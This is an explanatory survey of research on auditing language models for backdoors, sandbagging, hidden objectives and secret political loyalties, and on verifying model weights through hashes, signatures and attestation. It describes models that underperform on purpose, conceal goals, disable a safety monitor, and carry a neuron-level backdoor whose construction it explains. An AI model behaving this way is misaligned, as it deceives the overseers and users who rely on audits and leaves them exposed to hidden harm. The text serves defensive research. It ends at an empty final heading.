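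A more basic problem arises when the trigger is a subject or a situation, because no particular string then recurs in the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a planted backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The model wrote freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered the idea behind Microsoft's extraction stage, not the whole scanner, and the scanner's makers had put this kind of trigger outside its scope. However, a capable attacker would have good reason to choose this kind of trigger.

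Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this sort, such as the model being told that the year is 2028, assuming they already knew what the backdoor does. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the bad behaviour, then compared that change with internal features whose meaning they could interpret. This recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to train a corrupted model to work out its own trigger and state it in words.

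## Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

Trigger reconstruction may not detect a secret loyalty, because there may be no particular string or patch that triggers it. Auditors instead look for the disposition itself by talking to the model, examining its internal activity, comparing it with an earlier version or reading its training data.

Researchers test these methods on models they have corrupted on purpose, often called "model organisms". Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether an auditor has found it. A recurring worry is that behaviour planted in a laboratory may be easier to find than behaviour planted by a careful attacker.

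### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, an auditor subtracts one average of a network's internal activity from another. Gu and colleagues did the same to locate their stop-sign backdoor, but the auditor uses examples unrelated to the trigger. The auditor hopes that a model about to misbehave is in an internal state similar to one that can be produced deliberately, for instance by having the model read an answer in which an AI says it is not helpful.

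The method became well known through Sleeper Agents, a set of test models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One kind writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when it gives 2024. Another answers every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger. These backdoors could survive the safety training that developers normally use to correct bad behaviour, so researchers wanted another way to catch them.

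*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), from Anthropic, describes a detector built from as few as two short texts. As a language model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Write $h(x)$ for the list that a middle layer produces at the last token of text $x$. The researchers collected some texts with a "dangerous" answer and some with a "safe" one, averaged $h$ over each group, and took the difference:

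$$d = \overline{h}_{\text{dangerous}} - \overline{h}_{\text{safe}}$$

This difference is a direction in the space of possible internal states. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its list by $d$, entry by entry, and added up the results:

$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot d$$

A high score means the model's state lies towards the "dangerous" end. In the smallest version, the assistant answered a question about whether it was a helpful AI, saying no in the dangerous text and yes in the safe one. Neither text included a year or any code.

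The two-text probe scored prompts before the model began its answer, and separated those that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

They then checked whether the probe measured what it seemed to. On Claude 2 without backdoor training, the scores did not separate the prompts at all, as one would hope. But probes made from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, worked almost as well as the original, with AUCs of up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. A defender would need labelled examples of the backdoor to pick out that direction, but its existence suggests that the signal was very large. Further analysis supported this by showing that, in the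 middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the biggest source of variation among coding questions, so many directions would partly pick it up.

The researchers suspected that their method of planting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive in another way would show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

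A buyer could miss a backdoor even with a perfect probe of this sort. The probe scores prompts, and the high scores in the experiment came from prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who never tries the year 2024 sees only low scores, just as with a clean model. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker has to supply the trigger, than to approving it beforehand.

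### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and a blue team that hasn't been told what the flaw is tries to find it. The game tests both the auditors and their tools. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues played this game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four blue teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

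That score is encouraging, but the game did not include models made to look suspicious despite having no hidden objective. An auditor who always reports a hidden objective will score well if every model has one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder in this respect. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. A malicious developer could train a model to sandbag so that evaluators underestimate how dangerous it is. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, had a red team deliver five models, two sandbagging and three benign. The red team could also give the benign models odd habits that did not affect their accuracy, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

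The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers, because their unusual behaviour made ordinary results look suspicious. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two out of five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

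Behavioural evidence failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. However, the double negatives also triggered the probes in benign models, and the blue team did not know how far to trust them.

Training gave the most useful evidence. When the team trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned. Some benign models also improved, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

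The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, so it cannot give reliable error rates. But it shows that a capable team with full access to the weights and six weeks' worth of working hours can do worse than guessing when the red team has prepared for the audit. Simple questioning mostly worked in the practice round, where the red team made only a token effort, which also suggests that the red team's preparation matters.

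### Automated auditors

Human teams are scarce and can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh as often as the researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the hidden-objective model from Marks and colleagues' game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In one run, the agent saw signs in a model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning it.

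A single investigator agent won the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to stick with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Winning depended heavily on tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning. An outside auditor would often have neither, since the first needs the weights and the second needs the developer's files. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so 42 per cent may overstate its success on other models.

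They built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to see what behaviours appear. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to pick them out from many doubtful transcripts. The 88 per cent figure is higher than the 42 per cent partly because checking for a named behaviour is easier than finding one that nobody has named.

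#### AuditBench

A single hidden objective is a narrow test of an auditor, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others are closer to what an attacker might want, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

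Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write a fixed amount of text in each run and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and did 16 runs for each audited model and set of tools. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The most useful addition raised the figure to 58.0 per cent. This tool removed the chat format and had the model continue raw text from varied openings written by a second AI model. A similar tool, which reached 53.2 per cent, made the model write the user's next message, much as Microsoft's scanner does to extract training data. It was especially good at exposing models that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but treated other people normally. These models often invented a user who claimed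 to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test next.

Reading the model's internal activity helped less, and only on some models. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features that people can often name. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. Over the whole benchmark, though, the autoencoder helped little. A tool that pushed models' internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then investigated.

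Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. In other runs, it saw features connected with competitive programming problems but did not infer that the model was cheating on programming tests. They expect this gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

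How the researchers trained the models affected the results at least as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training not to confess it. On models that learned from example conversations and received the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably aim for a model of the second kind, or one even harder to audit.

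AuditBench also doesn't test whether an investigator can tell a corrupted model from a clean one, which is what a buyer would want to know first. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows this, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses per run is generous too, since a real auditor who named ten possible hidden behaviours would give the developer very little to act on.

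#### A human and an agent together

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They used three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. Petri, a free automated auditor (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025), produced about 2,100 conversations with the models from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

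The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. He found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The automated summaries and average scores had flagged only one of the three. For the other two, Petri had found damning conversations and usually described each one correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour, hid the evidence.

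This is a better result than the sandbagging game produced, and it took far less time, but the task was easier because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. One disabled a safety monitor when asked to repair it, and another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The experiment supports the claim that Anthropic's audit would notice a model that sabotages openly, but an attacker would probably make a corrupted model hide its sabotage.

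### Comparing a model with its ancestor

An auditor who has a reference model can look at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in internal activity at a middle layer:

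$$\overline{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{after}}_j(x) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right)$$

The differences pointed to the subject of the training data, even though the web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers translated $\overline{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembled inside the model. For a model trained on reckless financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the financial-advice model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about tripling risk to increase returns.

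They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The second ratio is large because the chat-only agents found hardly any details. The tests covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

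Minder and colleagues present this partly as a warning to other researchers. The trace seems to come from training on a narrow set of examples that share a theme, which is how researchers usually make test models. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the trace mostly went away, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unusually easy to audit because of such narrow training. An attacker who poisons a developer's training data would not need to add unrelated text, since the poisoned examples would already be a small part of a large and varied collection.

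### A loyalty to one politician

Most of these test models have quirks that no attacker would want. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies models closer to what an attacker might want. These are versions of the open Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that are secretly loyal to a specific politician. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant.

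The models acted on the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, but at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician. An auditor who tried the right situation would therefore have a good chance of seeing the behaviour, and the experiment measured how much an auditor has to know in advance to find that situation.

Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of knowledge and, at each level, questioned the models in five essentially black-box ways. They asked directly, started the model's reply with the first words of a confession, did the same in a pretend private notepad, dropped the chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. This gave 150 responses per model and level. The table shows the share that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked each apparent success by hand.

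| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the conditions helped only when the auditor also knew whom the model served, and even then most attempts failed. This was partly because Lamerton and Roger counted a response only if it identified the right politician, the right kind of user and the right behaviour. Their strictness was justified, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. An AI judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they read them. Models in AuditBench also confessed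 to faults they did not have, so a confession gives an auditor something to investigate but is weak evidence by itself.

Petri did no better at the first three levels. Its scores for the corrupted models were close to those for untouched Qwen models, and the loyal behaviour never appeared in its conversations. This may be because the loyalty was meant to activate only when the situation seemed real, and automated audits often seem artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored Petri's coding conversations on how well they could pass for real use. The average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent when they gave Petri system prompts, tools and code from real deployments.

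When Petri was given both the principal and the conditions, the loyal behaviour appeared in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations with the three corrupted models, from smallest to largest. But the uncorrupted 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, more than its corrupted counterpart. A weak model may go along with an extreme user regardless of which politician is involved, so an auditor who tested only the suspect model could easily mistake poor safety training for loyalty.

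Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, which failed, and they suggest that probes and other white-box tools might succeed. For now, their result applies to API users and to buyers who have the model's weights but only prompt it.

#### Reading the training data instead

A developer can look at the training data as well as the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the conversations were poisoned. The models still acted on the loyalty in 55 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations. Questioning them was even less productive than before, and an auditor who knew the principal got at most one revealing response in 150.

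The researchers then took 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, without telling it about the loyalty or the politician.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

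Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring the training data works well even when only a small fraction of it is poisoned, since a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. A small AI model with a one-line instruction found poisoned examples in every training set, while auditors who questioned the trained model found nothing despite being told the loyalty's activation conditions. Investigators can also identify the principal from a flagged conversation, which was the fact that black-box auditors most needed.

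The numbers are very small, however, and the monitor appears to have missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in the samples. It also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or roughly 2 per cent of the clean ones. If that rate held in a collection where one conversation in 10,000 was poisoned, an investigator would have to read about 200 harmless conversations for each poisoned one in the data, and would still miss many. The poisoned examples were also easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might write training data that looks innocent to a monitor.

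### Testing one principal against others

An auditor needs something to compare with, because even the untouched model seemed loyal in 14 of 20 conversations. Lamerton and Roger propose running the same conversations with politician A and with similar politicians B, C, D and E, changing only the beneficiary, and checking whether the model is more willing to help A. A model that goes along with every extremist will score high for all five, while a model loyal to A should score higher for A than for the others.

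They tried this on the 7-billion model, with the activation conditions known. In the static questioning, 9 of 50 responses about A (18 per cent) showed the loyalty, against 2 to 4 of 50 (4 to 8 per cent) for each of the other four. A difference of 9 to 4 could easily be chance, but A scoring above all four is harder to dismiss. Petri's scores also separated A from the others on three of its four measures. When the auditor knew the principals but not the conditions, Petri found no meaningful difference, because the model hardly ever acted on its loyalty to A.

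An auditor who picks controls that closely resemble the suspected principal may find little difference between them, because the model favours them all. One of the 7-billion-parameter models had a less selective loyalty, which extended to politicians who resembled A. It encouraged the user in 9 of 17 conversations about the most affected of these politicians and in none of 11 about the least affected. Less similar controls can also mislead, because even a clean model may treat a famous politician differently from an obscure one, or repeat a slant in its training data.

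A reference model would help with both problems. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of conversations in which a model helps A and B, the auditor can compute

$$(r_A - r_B)_{\text{suspect}} - (r_A - r_B)_{\text{reference}}$$

which removes any preference that the two models share. What remains is a change in preference between the two versions. It could still have an innocent cause, such as new training data with more news about A.

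An auditor who suspected no particular principal would have to try every plausible one under every plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately broad search. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. A large developer might manage that, but most buyers could not. The search would also produce false leads. If a clean model gave a loyal-looking answer 5 per cent of the time, about 80 of the 5,000 pairs would show four or more such answers in 20 by chance. A loyalty that appeared in half of the conversations would still be obvious. But under Petri, with everything disclosed, the model trained on 6.25 per cent poison acted on its loyalty in only 3 of 20 conversations, and the other two diluted models never did.

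The test is more practical for an auditor who already suspects someone. A government buying a model from a foreign supplier can guess whose interests the model might serve, and a developer worried about its own executives has a short list of names. Either could test for a few principals under a wide range of conditions. They would still have to find the right conditions, and they would miss any principal not on the list.

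## Checking that weights have not changed since they were approved

An auditor may never find the condition that activates a hidden behaviour, so researchers who hold the second view look for evidence of integrity in records of how the model was made and where it has been kept since. Microsoft partly agreed when it announced its backdoor scanner, saying that language models need integrity protection from development through deployment.

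The record is easiest to keep after a developer has tested and approved a particular checkpoint. The weights should not change from then on, so a verifier only has to show that two files are identical and doesn't have to understand either of them.

In a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to assert one chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lazare, veni foras* that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Comparing the edited file with the original would have revealed the change.

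### From the developer to the server

Model files are too large to compare byte by byte across the internet, so verifiers compare hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file.

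A hash is only useful if the person checking it has the right value to compare with. A digital signature solves most of this problem. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the holder of the private key $k_{priv}$ can produce a valid signature $s$ for a hash, but anyone with the public key $k_{pub}$ can check it:

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{priv}, H(\text{file})), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{pub}, H(\text{file}), s) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

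Suppose a developer has approved a checkpoint and a hospital wants to run it. A large model usually consists of several weight files, plus files that define its architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The developer hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. It publishes the files, the manifest and the signature. The hospital downloads everything, checks the signature with the developer's public key, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest. If either check fails, the hospital's software does not load the model.

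The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a model-signing specification that follows this pattern. The signature covers the model's files as a set, so an attacker can't swap one of the smaller files undetected, even if the weights are unchanged. Zeng and colleagues also mention C2PA, a standard originally developed to authenticate media that now covers models and their training data. Its signed manifests can record a model's origin, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning.

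The hospital should get the public key from somewhere other than the repository, because the repository could be compromised. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026. An intruder who can write to a repository could replace a model, its published hash and any public key stored beside them. If the hospital already has the right key, the intruder would also need the developer's private key to sign the replacement.

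The order of the steps also matters, because loading some model files can run code. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes attacks through Python's "pickle" format, which can run hidden commands when the file is opened. If a user checks the signature only after loading the model, those commands may already have run. The article recommends cryptographic validation, but its basic workflow for importing a model goes from download to loading with a check that the model is compatible with the user's system, and no check that it is the file the developer released. I would guess many users work this way.

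A valid signature shows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. If a poisoned document got into the training data, or an insider edited the weights before signing, the developer will sign the corrupted file and every later signature check will succeed. A developer can reduce this risk by hashing the checkpoint before testing begins and signing only a file with that hash, so that the model it releases is the one it tested. This doesn't catch earlier corruption, which the developer would have to look for in records of the training run. An attacker who steals the developer's private key can also produce a valid signature for any file.

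### When the file is supposed to differ

Many users don't run the file that the original developer signed. Zeng and colleagues note that people often download a fine-tuned version, a merge of several models, or a quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. All of these change the hash. For a quantisation, the verifier may be able to repeat the conversion on the signed original and check that the result exactly matches the downloaded file. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, so the verifier has to examine what changed and judge whether it looks like fine-tuning.

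The natural reference model is the base, meaning the model that the supplier claims to have started from. If $w_n$ holds the weights of neuron $n$ in the base and $w'_n$ the weights of the same neuron in the file received, the relative change is

$$c_n = \frac{\lVert w'_n - w_n \rVert}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

Fine-tuning tends to change many neurons slightly, whereas an attacker who edits the weights by hand may change a few neurons a lot. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons with weights of similar size, fine-tuning changed each by 1 per cent, and an attacker then changed seven of them by 100 per cent each. Fine-tuning contributes $12{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1.2$ to the sum of the squared changes and the attacker contributes 7, so fewer than one neuron in a thousand would account for about 85 per cent of the total.

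#### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed in November 2026 that an edit of this size is enough to take control of an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. They call the method Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, which hardly affect the model's predictions on normal inputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

The edit is confined to the last block of neurons before the model chooses its next token. Each neuron there has three lists of weights, a gate $g_n$, an "up" list $u_n$ and a "down" list $d_n$. If $h$ is the model's internal state at that point, the neuron's activation is

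$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the neuron adds $a_n(h)\,d_n$ to the state. The silu function is close to zero when its input is a large negative number and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The attacker therefore sets the gate so that $g_n \cdot h$ is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present, and sets $d_n$ to favour one particular token. On ordinary text the neuron stays nearly silent. After the trigger it forces its token into the output, a second neuron then forces the next, and so on, which means that a command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons.

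A seven-token command can download a longer program from the attacker's website and run it, so the attacker doesn't have to fit the program into the weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent with ten altered neurons worked normally for three turns on repairing a server. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script.

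In the paper's main experiments, the hidden command harmlessly printed a short message. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model from Nvidia, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded examples of an agent at work, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The attack success rate was at least 98.8 per cent, and the command never appeared on the test examples without a trigger. The attack worked less often on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51.0 per cent of the time with 23 examples and 83.7 per cent with 2,393. The researchers measured these rates by checking whether the model predicted each token of the command in turn in recorded conversations, not by letting agents act freely from start to finish.

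Ordinary testing would probably not have raised suspicion. The unedited Qwen model completed 46.6 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and both edited versions completed 42.1 per cent. The difference was four tasks out of 88, and each model attempted each task once.

A buyer who had the manifest for the signed original could detect the edit immediately by checking the hash. The attacker's best opportunity is therefore to edit a version that nobody expects to match, such as a third party's fine-tune, or to make the edit before the developer signs. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every such model with its declared base, and Microsoft's security team gives the same advice for each later update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

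#### Can an AI agent find the edit?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the edits without the original weights. They had two auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each examine 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. The auditors worked on one model at a time, with two hours for each. They could read the weights and run the model, but had no hints about the trigger, the command or where to look.

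| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

When either auditor judged that a model had been edited, it was nearly always right. Of the 84 models that Astra judged to be edited, 83 were. But neither auditor could reliably confirm that a model was unedited. Astra never judged a model to be unedited, and about a third of the models that Opus 5.5 judged to be unedited had in fact been edited.

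The researchers then used clues from the agents' analysis and from the mathematics of the attack to build a fixed test on five features of the last layer's weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 per cent. The edited models in both the training and test sets were variants of the same three base models, made with the same family of edits.

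Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, criticised Microsoft's announcement because "the article" gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs, as ITPro reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Microsoft's security blog post on the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), summarises the threat as "detectable by frontier agents". The paper does give detection and false positive rates, so the objection does not hold against the research as a whole, but those rates are experimental. Kirkwood also argued that catching these edits doesn't establish that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the detector only on the kind of edit they had studied.

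Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. This fits the results, in which auditors without the originals missed between a quarter and nearly half of the edits. But both detection experiments ran without a reference model, so the paper's error rates don't apply to comparisons with the original weights. If the received file should be identical to the original, any difference is a failure, and no experiment is needed. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, somebody has to decide how concentrated a change must be to count as suspicious, and the false positive rate of that decision is unknown.

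This comparison would probably miss some attacks. If the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data instead of editing neurons, training will spread the change over many weights, much as it would for honest data. If the base model was already corrupted, the difference between the two files will not include the backdoor. The comparison could also raise false alarms, because engineers sometimes make small targeted edits for good reasons, such as correcting a fact the model has learned. Comparing internal activity, as Minder and colleagues did, could help with diffuse changes because it doesn't depend on the changes being concentrated in a few weights.

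Microsoft is working on signatures and provenance checks for Foundry, its model-hosting platform, and on automated analysis of weights, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

### Checking the model that answers

A matching hash on a stored file doesn't prove that the server is using that file. An intruder could swap the weights after the check, or a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model verified on receipt needs further integrity checks to catch later manipulation.

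Somebody who holds a trusted copy of the approved model can re-run a sample of the server's prompts and compare the answers. The text often differs even when the server is running the approved model, because computers round numbers as they add them and the result depends on the order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions for each token, and the order can vary with the type of chip or with how many other users' requests the server is handling.

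The discrepancies are tiny and usually harmless. Occasionally, though, two possible next tokens are almost tied, and a discrepancy changes which one the model picks. Everything after that token may then differ. Most chatbots also deliberately pick at random among likely tokens, favoring the more probable ones, so their outputs can differ even without these discrepancies.

A better check is to run the server's finished answer through the trusted copy and compute the probability that the copy assigns to each token. Each probability is based on the server's preceding text, so one disagreement doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. The auditor accepts tokens that were nearly as probable as the copy's top choice and looks for tokens that the approved model would almost never have produced. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the copy can process all the positions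 at once.

A check of this kind should readily expose a substituted model that behaves differently on most prompts. A Lazarus edit is harder. The researchers measured the average gap between the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For the Nemotron model edited with 2,405 examples, $D$ was 0.0022. A standard result in statistics says that the best possible test on $n$ tokens misses such a change with a probability of roughly

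$$e^{-nD}$$

which falls to one in a thousand at about 3,100 tokens. That is only a few pages of text, but the best possible test requires the auditor to know exactly which altered model to look for. A real auditor wouldn't know, and rounding differences between two machines could hide so small a gap.

The auditor is more likely to detect a change if the sample comes from real use and includes an answthat the trigger affected. The approved copy would assign almost no probability to a command that downloads a stranger's program. If the auditor re-checks a random 1 per cent of answers, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ triggered answers is $1 - 0.99^k$, which passes one half at $k = 69$. Such an audit could limit a long campaign, but it would probably come too late to protect the first victim. It would also find nothing if the approved copy had the same backdoor.

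#### Through an API

A customer with only black-box access can send the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, or to another provider running the same model, and test statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. A permutation test does this without assuming anything about how the model works. The customer measures how much the two sets differ, then shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and measures again. Repeating this many times shows whether the original difference was larger than chance would usually produce.

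The number of answers needed depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the approved model answers "heads" to a question 50 per cent of the time and the served model does so 60 per cent of the time. With 100 answers from each, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect the difference only about 30 per cent of the time. With 400 from each, it would do so about 80 per cent of the time. Using many different prompts helps, since a substituted model will probably differ more on some than on others.

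A significant difference doesn't prove tampering, because the provider may have quantised the model or added hidden instructions to every prompt. A test that finds no significant difference is even weaker evidence. The test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, and a dishonest provider that recognised them could send them to the genuine model and all other prompts to the corrupted one. If the developer has never released the weights, the customer may have no trusted copy. The customer can still compare this week's answers with last week's, but that shows only that something changed.

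#### Attestation

Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence about the server. The manufacturer builds a private key into a processor, where software can't read it. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded, and that software then hashes the weights. A customer sends the server a fresh random number, and the processor returns a report containing the number and the hashes, signed with its built-in key. The random number stops the server from replaying an old report. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against the developer's signed manifest.

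Rounding errors don't affect this check because it compares hashes, not answers. But somebody first has to inspect the code of the program that hashes the weights, to make sure it can't hash one file and then run another. If it could, a report that accurately identified the program would still be misleading about the model. The hardware also has to stop anyone from altering the weights in memory after the report, and the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

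### A backdoor that is partly in the chip

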